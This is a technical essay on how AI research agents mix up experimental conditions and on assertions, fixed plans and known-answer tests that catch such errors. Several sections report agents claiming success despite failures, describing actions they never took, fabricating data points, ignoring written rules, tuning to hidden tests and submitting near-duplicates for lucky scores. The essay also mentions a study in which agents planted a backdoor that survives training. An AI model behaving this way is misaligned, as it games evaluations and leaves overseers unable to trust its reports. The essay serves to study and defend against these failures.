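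The pseudocode in the paper is weaker than the formula. It looks for an entry for each dataset and for the new method, accepts approximate name matches, and never looks up the baseline or compares two numbers. The step that combines the levels then does not use the result. Approximate matching is also risky when conditions have names as similar as "tuned" and "tuned-pressure".

Yu and colleagues are also testing their own framework, on tasks, fault types and scores that they chose. "Clean" means that a run passed ABE-Ralph's checks, so a run with a fault that those checks miss is counted as clean. The checks can also fail a run whose results are sound. In one of the two naming faults, the numbers failed only because their file had an unexpected name. All 17 faulty runs took place with a contract in force.

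ABE-Ralph scored 58.8 out of 100 on the team's overall measure, against 51.0 for Claude Code with equivalent instructions. That measure reflects how reliable and complete the work is, not how many faults the checks find. When the team removed one level at a time, the average score fell by 5.5 points without the second level, 1.6 without the third and 0.7 without the first. But the team removed levels by deleting instructions from the agent's prompt, which also changed other behavior. For example, without the third level, the agent no longer searched for reference code. The drops are therefore weak evidence of which faults each check catches.

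### Losing the plan during a long project

A contract helps only while the agent follows it. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts at the research lab Lossfunk to take a machine-learning idea all the way to a paper. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, plans and evaluation, and Claude Code wrote and ran the experiments. Three attempts failed. The fourth produced a paper that Agents4Science 2025, a conference for work with AI first authors, accepted. Trehan and Chopra saw six recurring failures:

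- Agents preferred libraries and data formats familiar from training, even when instructions named others.
- When code was slow or kept failing, they replaced the planned method with a simpler one.
- Over long sessions, they lost track of earlier decisions and settings.
- They announced success despite obvious failures.
- They lacked the practical knowledge that experts in a field leave unwritten.
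- They did not notice flawed designs, such as an experiment with only one random seed.

The first three can mix conditions directly. In one project, the plan was to combine a model of a game world with tree search, which compares possible sequences of moves. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so Claude Code rewrote the program around a simpler technique. The results kept the name of the tree-search method, which an evaluating agent later called a misnomer. Both this method and the baseline then had a catastrophe rate of exactly zero because the test was too easy. A merge would also produce identical scores, so it is impossible to tell the two explanations apart from the scores alone.

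The coding agent often declared its own hyperparameters (settings such as how fast a model learns) instead of reading them from the plan, so the people supervising the project could no longer tell what the experimental conditions were. The team added a shared settings file and instructed the agents to use it in every task, but the agents did not always do so.

The successful project was an alignment experiment, and it contained an error that could have merged two conditions. It tested whether a model's answers become inconsistent when a user tries to trick it into giving harmful help. One of its datasets, HarmBench-Contextual, stores each harmful request in one field and the accompanying context in another. At first, the agent's code read only the usual prompt field, so a test labeled "contextual" ran without its context. If the experiment had compared requests with and without context, the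 two conditions would have been identical. Trehan and Chopra report that the project succeeded despite the problem.

Four ideas with one implementation each are too few to estimate a failure rate, and Trehan and Chopra stress that they observed the patterns but did not measure them. Similar lapses occur elsewhere. In *The Safeguards Have to Run*, Meiklejohn describes an agent whose first program reused a 90-second rule that the project's own written method had warned against.

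One cause is the limit on how much text a model can process at once. When a session grows too long, the surrounding software replaces the early part with a summary. In a bug report about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the summary left out files that the agent had already edited, and the agent started again with a new plan. A summary that left out which adapter was loaded, or which output file came from a failed trial, could similarly lead the agent to mix up experimental conditions.

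### Errors that raise no alarm

That bug is one of 255 that Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected from four popular agent tools (Codex, Gemini-CLI, LangChain and CrewAI) for *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*. They selected bugs that appear only when a model gives a particular response and the software around it handles that response badly. The most common symptom was a silent error (108 cases, 42%), followed by crashes (71), visible error messages (34), endless retries (33) and hangs (9).

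These faults are in the tools rather than in research code, and none involves mixed conditions, but they matter here because every experiment an agent runs passes through such a tool. When a model ignored an instruction, the error was silent in 54 of 67 cases, because the model still produced fluent, well-formed output. When a model invented a statement, the error was silent in 18 of 20 cases. In one such case, the agent described opening a browser's developer tools and inspecting network traffic, although it had no access to those tools and the log contained no such actions. An agent could likewise falsely report that it had checked which adapter was loaded. The 42% does not apply to agents' errors in general, because the sample contains only bugs that users noticed, reported and discussed, and users are least likely to notice silent ones.

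An example from scientific code suggests how convincing such errors can be. In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability*, Bhave, Simon and colleagues (2026) used coding agents at Idaho National Laboratory to add two test cases to TMAP8, a program that simulates how tritium, a radioactive fuel for fusion, moves through materials. In the first, the agent translated a published model into code but left out a term for the repair of defects when a material is heated, a point on which the original paper was ambiguous. The simulation overestimated the trapped tritium and barely responded to defect repair. Automated checks alone had missed the omission, and it took human review and extensive testing to find it.

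In the second case, the agent had to read data points off a published graph. It ignored some points and made up others without expressing any doubt, and the team eventually did the work by hand. The invented points are fabrication. The missing term is a wrong implementation, but it could have the same effect as a merge. A comparison of materials with and without heat repair would show too small a difference, because the program left out the process that makes them differ.

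Agents also do little when a tool fails silently. *SilentProbe* (2026) examines online data services that return an empty result instead of an error when a query uses an unrecognised term. Agents received an empty result in 94 of 192 tasks. They tried another term in only 11 of those, and never recovered the missing data. An analysis script can fail in the same way if it looks for "tuned_pressure" in a file that uses a hyphen.

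Agents often continue despite a warning that something has failed. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents received counts from faulty services, some with a warning attached. They reported the suspect count anyway in 64.4% of the runs with a warning, often while mentioning the warning. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. The faults were in data services, so the figures do not transfer to condition labels, but an agent that sees "adapter not found, using base model" in a log may well continue the experiment anyway.

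### Hundreds of results under unreadable names

Arcadia Impact's alignment team studied what happens when agents produce alignment results faster than people can read them. In each of three projects, a group of Claude agents, usually four to six, submitted findings to a shared leaderboard. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. In the first project, the agents taught a model bundles of made-up concepts. In the second, they planted a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, that had to survive further training. In the third, they gathered evidence for a claim that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers.

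The second run was the most successful. The agents quickly reached the top of the assigned scale, devised harder tests of their own, and found a way to make the backdoor last. But their descriptions became steadily harder to follow. In one late submission, they called a condition "meta-alone non-contrastive mb-meta-s0" and said it completed a two-by-two comparison, the same design as the invented example, with four cells and four names. Readers can't tell whether the right model is behind a name if they can't work out what the name means.

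Researchers' expectations made the problem worse. The researcher on the first project reported that it had gone well. The team then copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. They found that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another was tuning its method directly to the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates in the hope of a lucky score. In a repeat of the third project, the researcher made the opposite mistake and dismissed a run that contained some real work. The team suspects that researchers who ask an AI to analyse the logs tend to have it look for what they already expect.

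None of the three projects produced a known case of mixed-up conditions, and most of the misbehaviour was deliberate attempts to raise scores. Questioning the agents detects deliberate misbehaviour better than it detects accidents, because an agent that does not know its adapter failed to load will sincerely give the wrong answer.

### Are agents' errors harder to spot than people's?

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, 2026) argues that reviewers would miss errors in agents' work more often than errors in human work, and gives five reasons. It warns that agents could produce a convincing but wrong case that a new AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the research. The argument is conceptual, and the paper doesn't measure how often reviewers miss either kind of error. Some of the five reasons apply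 to condition mixing much more than others.

*Optimisation pressure.* Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss. Reviewers seldom see which weights produced a result, so they rarely penalise mixed-up conditions. Training would not particularly encourage this error either, because merging or swapping conditions makes a result wrong without making it more attractive. Debugging probably has more effect on which mix-ups remain. An agent investigates a deception rate of 0% or 100% but not one of 10%, so it misses mix-ups that produce believable numbers. Human researchers debug the same way.

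*Alien mistakes.* Agents may make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think of. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file `scheming_test.py` and so reveals to the model that it is being tested. Condition mixing doesn't fit this category well, because people mixed up group codes and drug bottles long before there were agents, but the way agents come to do it may be unfamiliar. A person who trained a model from scratch because the download failed would probably remember that when writing the paper, whereas an agent may have no record of it if its early work has been reduced to a summary.

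*Correlated research.* Copies of one model share weights and training, and therefore habits, so they are likely to mix up conditions in the same way. Suppose each of ten experiments has a 5% chance of a merge that hides a harmful effect. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten trillion. If the errors would all come from one shared loading function, the chance is 5%, and the ten false null results would appear to confirm one another. Asking another copy of the agent to write the tests may not help, because the code and its tests can then fail together, as Bhave and colleagues also warn. One-off slips, such as appending answers to the wrong file, would be less correlated.

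Agents produce more research, so there are more errors in total and less time to review each result. Mixed-up conditions are especially easy to miss when review time is short, because a summary table does not reveal them and someone has to open the files. At 200 submissions in 16 hours, a new result arrives about every five minutes, and spending half an hour on the files behind each would take 100 hours.

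Mixed-up conditions hardly involve the problem that future alignment research may depend on concepts humans cannot follow and arguments they cannot evaluate. A swap of conditions is easy to understand once someone has found it. The obstacle in Arcadia's logs was poor naming, which an agent could fix by writing a plain description of each condition.

### Is silent mixing a checkable mistake?

Bowkis and colleagues do not expect the worst errors to come from code. They divide research tasks into crisp ones, where success can be verified and experts agree on the right answer, and fuzzy ones, where neither is true. Writing code for an experiment is one of their examples of a crisp task, while deciding what the experiment implies about a model's safety is fuzzy.

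Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar divide. They gave agents six days, $3,000 in model credits and the research questions from two unpublished papers, then asked the original authors to review the results. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but both of the agents' papers were clear rejections, with small datasets and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence. This supports the view that judgement is harder for agents than engineering. It does not show that the agents labelled every result correctly, because an experiment can run to completion with two labels swapped.

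Most condition mixing is crisp as Bowkis and colleagues define the term, because experts who saw the request sent to the model would agree on whether the tuned or the base weights produced an answer. But a clean exit and believable scores do not show which weights ran. Chen and colleagues identify the same gap in their study of bugs in agent tools, where many silent errors have no reliable test that separates a correct result from a plausible wrong one. The mistake can be checked only if somebody has written down what each condition should contain and kept evidence of what ran.

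Even then, some cases require judgement. Bowkis and colleagues concede that tasks which appear crisp contain many small decisions, as the RAG experiment shows. When retrieval fails and the model answers from memory, whether that answer belongs under "RAG" depends on what the experiment is for. A company that wants to know how well its system serves customers should count it, because customers will meet the same failures. A researcher measuring what retrieval contributes should exclude it or report it separately. Because the code is identical in both cases, a reviewer can tell whether the label is wrong only if the plan states the purpose of the comparison.

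## Assertions that stop a run when a condition is wrong

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a given condition is false at that point. In Python, `assert len(answers) == 500` ends a run that has produced only 499 answers. An invariant is a condition that should stay true for the whole run, for example that testing never changes the base model's weights. A program enforces an invariant by asserting it at every step. Both kinds of check crash the run on an error that could otherwise go unnoticed.

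To catch mixed-up conditions, an assertion needs a written plan to compare with what the program really did.

### Four assertions for four conditions

For the invented deception experiment, the plan fits in a few lines:

    PLAN = {
        "base-neutral":   {"weights": "9f2c", "prompt": NEUTRAL},
        "base-pressure":  {"weights": "9f2c", "prompt": PRESSURE},
        "tuned-neutral":  {"weights": "41d7", "prompt": NEUTRAL},
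        "tuned-pressure": {"weights": "41d7", "prompt": PRESSURE},
    }

`NEUTRAL` and `PRESSURE` stand for the full text of the two system prompts. The strings beside "weights" are fingerprints, or hashes, shortened here to four characters. A fingerprint is a short string that a program computes from a file or a set of weights. In practice, two different sets of weights never have the same full-length fingerprint.

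The simplest assertion checks that every planned condition is present. After the run, `rows` holds one entry per answer:

    assert {r["condition"] for r in rows} == set(PLAN)

This check would stop an experiment whose baseline never ran, before a script could fill the empty cell with another condition's result. It would also stop a run that saved its answers under "tuned_pressure" when the plan calls the condition "tuned-pressure".

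A second assertion checks that each condition has an answer to every question and no question twice:

    for name in PLAN:
        ids = [r["question"] for r in rows if r["condition"] == name]
        assert sorted(ids) == list(range(1, 501))

This assertion is stricter than checking that each file has 500 answers. If a script shuffles the base and tuned answers together and splits them into two files of 500, the counts are right, but the assertion fails because each file contains some questions twice and lacks others. It also fails when 100 base answers end up in the tuned file. But it passes if the two files exchange their answers to the same 100 questions.

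The settings of two conditions should differ only in the factor under study:

    def differences(a, b):
        return {k for k in a.keys() | b.keys() if a.get(k) != b.get(k)}

    assert differences(settings["base-pressure"],
                       settings["tuned-pressure"]) == {"adapter"}

The full design needs four such comparisons, two for the adapter and two for the prompt. Each comparison leaves out the location of the output file, which has to differ. The assertion stops the run if the settings also differ in temperature, which controls how random the answers are, because the experiment would be confounded. It also stops the run if the settings do not differ at all, because the two conditions would be merged. In Prism, Thomson's four-agent system, comparing the treatment and control instructions would have exposed a failed text replacement immediately.

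All three assertions trust names. The fourth looks at the weights and the prompt themselves, just before each call:

    assert fingerprint(model) == PLAN[name]["weights"]
    assert system_text(request) == PLAN[name]["prompt"]

Here `system_text` extracts the system prompt from the text the program is about to send to the model, after filling in templates and shortening any long input. The match has to be exact because, if the pressure prompt is the neutral prompt plus one more paragraph, a search for the neutral text would succeed in both conditions.

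Adapters make fingerprinting harder because they leave the base weights in memory unchanged. One solution is to merge the adapter into the base weights before the run, which gives the tuned model a complete set of weights with its own fingerprint.

A check at the moment of the call can't catch a label that goes wrong later, as in the *JAMA* trial, where a program reversed the group codes during data preparation. The program should therefore save the fingerprint with each answer, and the analysis script should check it again:

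    for r in rows:
        assert r["weights"] == PLAN[r["condition"]]["weights"]

The same applies to the prompt. With both checks in place, the four assertions cover the following errors:

| Assertion | Merge | Swap | Partial mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every planned condition is present | No | No | No |
| Every question appears exactly once in each condition | No | No | Only if it leaves gaps or duplicates |
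| Settings differ only in the declared factor | Only if the settings themselves are identical | No | No |
| Weights and prompt match the plan | Yes | Yes | Yes, if checked for every answer |

Only the last assertion can detect a swap, because it ties a particular fingerprint to a particular name. The other three give the same result if someone swaps the labels "base" and "tuned".

The planned fingerprint has to come from the training run that made the adapter. If an agent computes it afterwards from whatever is in the folder called "tuned", the check again relies on the folder's name to identify the tuned adapter, just as the MDMA study relied on the bottle's label to identify the drug.

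A model with the correct weights and prompt can still give a wrong answer. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 116 confirmed silent errors in torch.compile, which vLLM uses to speed up models by translating their code. In five of them, torch.compile reuses a stored translation after the model's internal state has changed. Switching between conditions could conceivably trigger such a bug, and all four assertions would still pass.

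A failed assertion also has to actually stop the run. In Python, it raises an ordinary error, so the fallback code that agents often write can catch the error and let the run continue. Running Python with the `-O` option removes assertions. It is safer to put the checks in a separate script that must succeed before the analysis can start.

### Rules that no code enforced

In August 2026, Meiklejohn published a full account of the project in which an agent reused a 90-second rule despite a written warning. The goal was to build SetScope, software that listens to a live show by the band Goose and names the song. The research agent, which Meiklejohn calls "the program", ran the experiments. Meiklejohn supplied the objective, the recordings and the rules, and abandoned two long stretches of work, which Meiklejohn calls "notebooks".

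In the first notebook, the rule was to keep training and test data apart. The program was learning to tell whether two recordings were performances of the same song. It paired recordings and divided the pairs at random between training and testing, so recording A could appear with B in training and with C in the test. The program's report showed a clean split because no pair was in both sets, but the model could score better on the test by recognising a recording from training.

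This must have affected most of the test set. Suppose each recording appears in five pairs and 80% of pairs go into training. A recording in a test pair is new to the classifier only if its other four pairs also landed in the test set, which has a probability of about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Correcting the split lowered the classifier's reported performance, but some real signal remained.

The program then turned to detecting improvisation. Where it lacked the real musical boundaries, it treated the first and last 90 seconds of a track as composed and the middle as improvised. Meiklejohn asked it to evaluate the detector on 44 performances that hadn't been used to set its cutoffs. Six were too short, and in the other 38 the detector repeatedly mistook composed passages in the middle for improvisation, so Meiklejohn stopped the notebook.

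The second notebook began on April 30 with a written method meant to prevent a repeat. The method banned the 90-second division and reserved every performance of five songs, 25 recordings, for one final test. The code used the 90-second division anyway. While the program was still choosing its method, its analyses opened 22 of the 25 reserved recordings, from four of the five songs. A label in a data file marked the recordings as reserved, but nothing prevented the program from reading them. By the time Meiklejohn stopped the work on May 6, the faulty division had spread into analyses, figures, two draft blog posts and listening exercises already sent to friends.

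Meiklejohn had also told the program on May 4 to delete everything from the first notebook. It cleared the project folder, but on May 17 an inventory found 1,120 generated files from the abandoned notebooks in a shared storage area outside that folder. A later notebook had used 131 of them to calculate a cutoff, and removing those files barely changed the cutoff.

The overlapping pairs and the opened recordings are cases of train-test leakage. The leftover files come closer to condition mixing, because data from abandoned work entered a calculation that was supposed to be new. If the old and new notebooks had been a treatment and a control, the same mistake would have been partial mixing.

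A few lines of code would have stopped each failure: an assertion that no recording appears on both sides of the split, file permissions that keep the reserved recordings closed until a logged release, and a source label on every generated file. Meiklejohn concludes, "A natural-language instruction can describe a safeguard. It cannot enforce one." An instruction is one part of the model's input and makes some code more likely than other code, but it doesn't stop the run if the agent writes something different. An assertion runs on whatever code the agent wrote, including code written long after the instruction was lost when the session was summarised.

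### What happens when agents are told to test

Agents can also be instructed to write their own checks. In September 2026, the software engineer Dan Luu published a large trial of such instructions. He had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol write a program for Zstd, a data compression format, and evaluated the results with hidden tests. Of the 26 versions of the prompt, one contained no testing instructions, and most of the others named a technique or tool, such as writing tests before code, feeding in random inputs, or proving properties mathematically. Four more conditions supplied a "skill", a longer file of instructions that the agent can open. Each condition had 80 runs at each of two effort levels.

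No instruction stood out. The plain prompt did better than average, and so did "Make no mistakes", which Luu had included as a joke and found indistinguishable from the plain prompt. The errors were programming errors, not mixed-up conditions, but the reasons the tests missed them also apply to swapped conditions.

Zstd stores some data in reverse order, and agents often got the direction wrong. Many of their tests missed this because the test data read the same in both directions. Where the format splits data into four streams, agents often tested it with four identical streams, which cannot reveal streams in the wrong order. An agent would make the same mistake if it tested its labeling code with the same dummy answer in all four conditions, because the test result would not change if two conditions were swapped.

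Other instructions changed how the agents' work looked more than what it checked. Agents told to write two versions and compare them usually wrote the same thing twice, including the bug. Some agents using the proof tool Verus proved that a statement implies itself. Of the 160 agents told to audit their code, 152 did, and nearly all of those reported and fixed something, but the 160 did only about as well as agents given no instructions.

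A short skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored best. It instructs the agent to name likely mistakes and plausible misreadings in advance, then find a check that gives different results for the right and wrong readings. This is good advice for condition labels too. But the agents almost never followed the skill's instruction to rederive results in a fresh session. In one run, the agent identified the reversed order as risky and audited it, but tested it with a palindrome, which is the same in either order and so couldn't reveal a mistake.

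Luu's trial also contained something close to partial mixing. Agents in one condition had access to a testing skill from the security company Trail of Bits, but only 108 of the 160 opened it. The other 52 were labeled as treated but worked without the skill. As with the failed retrievals in the RAG experiment, whether they belong under that label depends on whether the question is about installing the skill or reading it.

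The distinction also changed the assessment of another skill, a popular one called ECC, which at first scored almost as well as the plain prompt. Seven agents never read it and nine read it only late, and all 16 produced fully correct programs. The agents that the skill did influence had below-average results. Luu found this by inspecting what the agents had done. An assertion that every run given the skill had opened its file would have automatically flagged the seven that never did.

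Luu mentions in an appendix that agents had set up the trial from a short prompt, and that a few striking early results came from errors in the set-up. After the errors were fixed, the result was mostly negative. The appendix does not describe the errors, so it is unclear whether they involved mixed-up conditions.

### Checking a design before it runs

Internet companies had a version of this problem a decade earlier, when they began to write experiments on their users as programs. Bakshy, Eckles and Bernstein (2014), in *Designing and Deploying Online Field Experiments*, introduced PlanOut, a small language that Facebook used to describe experiments separately from its product code. Tosch, Bakshy and colleagues (2019), in *PlanAlyzer*, built a tool that reads a PlanOut script and looks for faults before any user takes part.

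One example in the PlanAlyzer paper is a two-by-two design that loses half its conditions without raising an error. The script assigns each user a video quality, 400 or 900, by feeding the user's ID into a fixed formula that imitates a random draw. It uses the same method to decide whether the user gets a second feature, but mistakenly feeds in the video quality instead of the ID. All users with the same video quality therefore get the same feature assignment. Only two of the four combinations ever occur, and the analysis can't separate the effects of the two factors. In the deception experiment, the assertion that every planned condition is present would catch this kind of error, but only after the run, whereas PlanAlyzer finds it by analysing the script.

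The tool also reports treatments that no user can receive, for instance because an earlier calculation set their probability to zero. It reports scripts that choose a treatment using a fact they do not save, such as the user's country, since the analysis cannot correct for an unrecorded fact. Tosch and colleagues insist on recording the treatment a user actually received, not just the intended one. For an AI experiment, that means saving the fingerprint of the loaded weights as well as the model's name from the settings file.

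Experts had already reviewed the Facebook scripts, which contained few real errors, so Tosch and colleagues tested PlanAlyzer by altering 50 of them. Some changes were harmless and others introduced faults. In this test, 92% of PlanAlyzer's warnings were correct (precision), and it found 92% of the faults (recall). A commentary in Communications of the ACM compares PlanAlyzer to a linter, a program that flags suspicious code, and recommends small pilot runs for problems such as faulty interactions with outside systems. A missing adapter is usually such a problem, because the script can be correct even when the file is absent.

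### Tools that supply the invariants

Writing assertions by hand takes effort, and several tools now try to supply them. The best tested is TrainCheck, which Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, built to find silent errors while a model is training. It learns its invariants from training programs that are known to work:

1. It runs the good programs and logs their calls to the software library and every change to the model and the optimizer, the component that updates the weights. It logs fingerprints of the weights because the weights themselves would take too much space.
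2. It fills in general templates from the log, such as "these two variables always have the same value" or "this event always happens during that call".
3. It tests each candidate against the log. If a candidate holds only sometimes, TrainCheck looks for a precondition that separates the cases where it holds from the rest, and drops the candidate if it finds none.
4. It watches a new training run and reports any violation.

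The motivating case was BLOOM-176B, a language model trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. A bug caused copies of some small layers to diverge across GPUs when they should have stayed identical. The usual measures of training progress looked normal, and the developers took ten days to notice the bug. TrainCheck inferred the relevant invariant from a run on two GPUs and, in a reproduction, caught the bug by the third training step.

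Jiang and colleagues reproduced 20 real silent errors, and TrainCheck found 18 of them within one step of the fault first occurring. Detectors that look for unusual changes in the loss or accuracy found two. On programs without known bugs, fewer than 2% of TrainCheck's checks gave false alarms when it had five or six good programs to learn from. A user may still have a lot to read, since in one case TrainCheck reported 100 violations, of which 52 were real.

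That case shows how TrainCheck could prevent a merge. A user had created the optimizer before preparing the model for several GPUs. The preparation replaced the model's weights, so the optimizer was updating weights the model no longer used, and the model learned nothing. In the deception experiment, the same bug would leave the "tuned" model identical to the base model. TrainCheck reported, among other things, that the optimizer's update step never changed the model.

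The two errors it missed also matter for experimental conditions. In one, training stopped too early because the program had miscalculated the number of steps. In the other, the function that saves the model left out some weights. An experiment tests the saved file, so even when a model trains correctly, the comparison can use a different model from the one that was trained.

A healthy training run can still belong to the wrong condition. Suppose the agent trains an adapter on neutral conversations, saves it as the one trained on deceptive conversations, and makes no other mistake. The optimizer updates the right weights, the copies agree, and every invariant holds. TrainCheck learns what good training runs have in common, but a condition is defined by how its runs differ from the others. An invariant general enough to carry over from someone else's program cannot contain that information,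 so it has to come from the experiment's own plan.

torchtest2 needs no earlier runs. Gwardys (2026), in *torchtest2*, combines 18 fixed checks that take about a second on a single batch of data, a batch being the group of inputs that a model processes together. Among other things, they test whether one training step changes every weight that should change and leaves the frozen ones alone. On 191 models that had played no part in its development, torchtest2 found 78% of the bugs that Gwardys inserted, compared with 40% for an older set of checks and 48% for a tool that monitors training.

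One of its checks tests whether the model mixes information between inputs in a batch. It replaces the first input with a copy of the second and confirms that the outputs for the other inputs stay the same. This exposed a real bug in GCViT, an image classifier in a widely used library. GCViT combined information from one image with parts of another, so its predictions depended on which other images were in the batch. If a language model had such a bug and a program put neutral and pressured questions in one batch, the pressure prompt could influence the answers to the neutral questions, even if the labels and weights were correct.

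Gwardys reports that torchtest2 could reach three of the nine silent bugs in a public collection from Stack Overflow, and three of 18 errors from the TrainCheck study. Most of the others were in the code around the model, such as the training loop and data handling, which is also where condition labels are.

*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn an existing test of ordinary software, which covers one fixed case, into a checker that can watch any run of the program. The checker keeps a small independent record of what should be true, called a shadow state. For a list, it might keep its own count of the items as the program adds and removes them, and compare that count with the program's. FlyCatcher produced 334 checkers from 400 tests of four large Java systems, and 300 of them raised no false alarm when the systems ran their full test suites. FlyCatcher's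 checkers caught 5.2 times as many inserted errors as an earlier tool's.

Nobody has reported using FlyCatcher on an alignment experiment, but its shadow state would suit one. A small separate program could record the question number and weights for each call, then compare its list with the output files at the end. This comparison would catch answers that a resumed run appended to the wrong file. To catch a missing adapter, the program would have to read the weights itself instead of relying on the name supplied by the experiment's code.

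### When the assertion repeats the agent's mistake

An obvious objection is that an agent that has misunderstood the experiment will write assertions with the same misunderstanding in them. Meiklejohn's split is a good illustration. Of these two assertions, the first would have passed and the second would have failed:

    assert not set(train_pairs) & set(test_pairs)
    assert not recordings(train_pairs) & recordings(test_pairs)

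An agent that thinks of the data as pairs will naturally write the first assertion. This is worse than having no assertion, because a reader who sees it pass will think the split is sound. Luu's palindromic tests show that this happens often, so the objection is serious. Three replies to it work best together.

One is to fix the plan before the agent writes any code, as in ABE-Ralph's contracts. The assertion then compares the program with a document that the agent can't adjust to fit its results. A person should write or approve the plan, and the agent should not have permission to edit it. This does not help if the plan is vague. Both assertions above are consistent with "keep training and test data separate", but only the second is consistent with "no recording appears in both sets".

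Someone else could also write the assertions. When FlyCatcher's language model writes a checker, it is given the tests but not the code they test, so it cannot copy the code's behaviour, including its bugs. An agent that writes condition checks could work from the plan and a description of the output files, without seeing the experiment's code. It is unclear how much this would help. A second copy of the same model may misread the plan in the same way, and in Luu's trial the 42 runs that handed their audit to a separate agent scored worse than the other audited runs, though Luu points out that agents may have asked for help mainly when they were already in difficulty.

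The most direct reply is to break the experiment on purpose and see whether the assertion fires. This requires no trust in whoever wrote the assertion. A trial with ten questions per condition is enough:

- Leave out the adapter in one condition, to create a merge.
- Exchange the "base" and "tuned" labels after the answers come back, to create a swap.
- Exchange the base and tuned answers to three of the questions, to create partial mixing.

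Each of these should stop the program, and the unbroken experiment should run to the end, which is easy to forget to check. Gwardys compared every broken model with a healthy copy, because an alarm that also goes off on the healthy copy isn't evidence of the bug. On a first set of 103 models, the older checks raised alarms on 18% of the healthy copies. They appeared to find 61% of the inserted bugs, but only 44% after Gwardys discounted alarms that the healthy copy had also set off.

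The break has to go into the code that runs the experiment, not the plan. If the program uses `PLAN` both to choose the weights and to check them, swapping two entries in `PLAN` changes both the choice and the check, so every assertion passes. The assertions would miss a real mistake in the plan for the same reason.

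## Tests whose correct answer is known in advance

In a known-answer test, the researcher runs a case with a known result through the experiment's own code, from the settings file to the final table, and checks that the right number appears under the right label. If it doesn't, something in the pipeline is wrong. The test covers more of the program at once than an assertion does, and it can reveal errors that nobody thought to check for.

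### Positive and negative controls

A positive control is a case that should produce a large effect, and a negative control is a case that should produce none. Neither is the same thing as the control condition, which belongs to the experiment itself. In the deception experiment, an agent can create such controls by replacing one ingredient and leaving the rest of the code alone:

| Replacement | Correct result | Error it would expose |
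|---|---|---|
| The pressure prompt becomes "Answer every question falsely" | Near 100% deception under both "pressure" labels, no change under "neutral" | Merged or swapped prompts |
| The tuned adapter becomes one trained to answer everything falsely | Near 100% under both "tuned" labels, no change under "base" | Adapters that do not load, or swapped model labels |
| The tuned adapter becomes an untrained one, which has no effect | The same rates under "tuned" as under "base" | Loading code that also changes something else, such as the prompt's format |
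| The model's answers become true answers written by hand | 0% in all four conditions | A scorer that marks honest answers as deceptive |

Twenty questions per condition are enough for the two lying controls, because 100% is easy to distinguish from 10%. Both controls can detect a swap, since the 100% would appear under the wrong label. But the lying adapter is a separate file, so its control will still load correctly and pass even if the path to the real adapter contains a typo.

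*Phantom Evidence* (2026), which deals with false positives in AI-generated science, argues that a negative control counts only if someone runs it after fixing the criteria for judging the result. The strength of a result is how often it appears when the claim is true, divided by how often it appears when the claim is false. Suppose a model picks the right item out of 100 in 90% of trials. If guessing succeeds 1% of the time, the strength is 90. If a control run shows that the right item turns up in 30% of trials for some other reason, such as leaked answers, the strength is 3.

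### Comparing a condition with itself

An A/A test runs the same condition under two labels, so the true difference is zero. According to *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024), a study of experiments on online platforms, companies routinely use these tests to validate their experimental setup.

In the invented example, the agent could run the base model with the pressure prompt under both the "base-pressure" and "tuned-pressure" labels. With 500 questions per label and a true rate of 10%, the two measured rates should differ by less than 3.7 percentage points in 95% of runs.

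This test is good at finding misfiling that depends on the outcome. In the earlier example, a program wrote retried answers to the tuned file, and all 50 deceptive answers from the base run ended up there. If the same thing happened in an A/A test, the "base" file would hold 450 answers, none of them deceptive, and the "tuned" file would hold 550, of which 100 (18%) were deceptive. Two identical conditions could not plausibly differ by that much.

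An A/A test can't detect a swap, because exchanging two identical conditions changes nothing. It also misses the omitted adapter, because a merge produces the same result expected from a working A/A test. A difference of zero can be a warning. Some programs save each answer and reuse it when a question repeats. If the program looks up saved answers by question alone, ignoring the model and the system prompt, the second condition will repeat the first one's answers. An A/A test would then return 500 pairs of identical texts, which is suspicious unless the settings remove all randomness from the model's output.

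A single A/A test at the usual 5% significance level raises a false alarm one time in 20. *t-Testing the Waters* (2025) recommends repeating the test many times and using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to check that the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the analysis is sound. The paper saves effort by drawing the repeated samples from existing data. That tests the statistics, but to detect mixed-up conditions the agent has to make new calls to the model, because the fault may lie in how the program runs or files those calls.

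### Counting the results

The cheapest known answer is the number of results in each condition. If 100 base results land in the tuned file, the counts are 600 and 400 where the plan says 500 and 500. The chi-square statistic adds up the squared deviations, each divided by the planned count:

(600 − 500)² / 500 + (400 − 500)² / 500 = 20 + 20 = 40

If each of the 1,000 results were equally likely to end up in either file, a split this uneven would occur about 2.5 times in ten billion. *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide to running website experiments, happens to use the same four numbers.

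Online companies call this a sample ratio mismatch. In *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in Online Controlled Experiments*, Fabijan and colleagues (2019) classified its causes using experiments from four software companies and more than 25 products. They compare it to a fever because it can have many different causes. About 6% of a year's experiments at Microsoft had a mismatch. At LinkedIn, the figure was once about 10% for experiments that analysed only users who met some condition. Both companies had been working on the causes for years, so less experienced teams may have higher rates.

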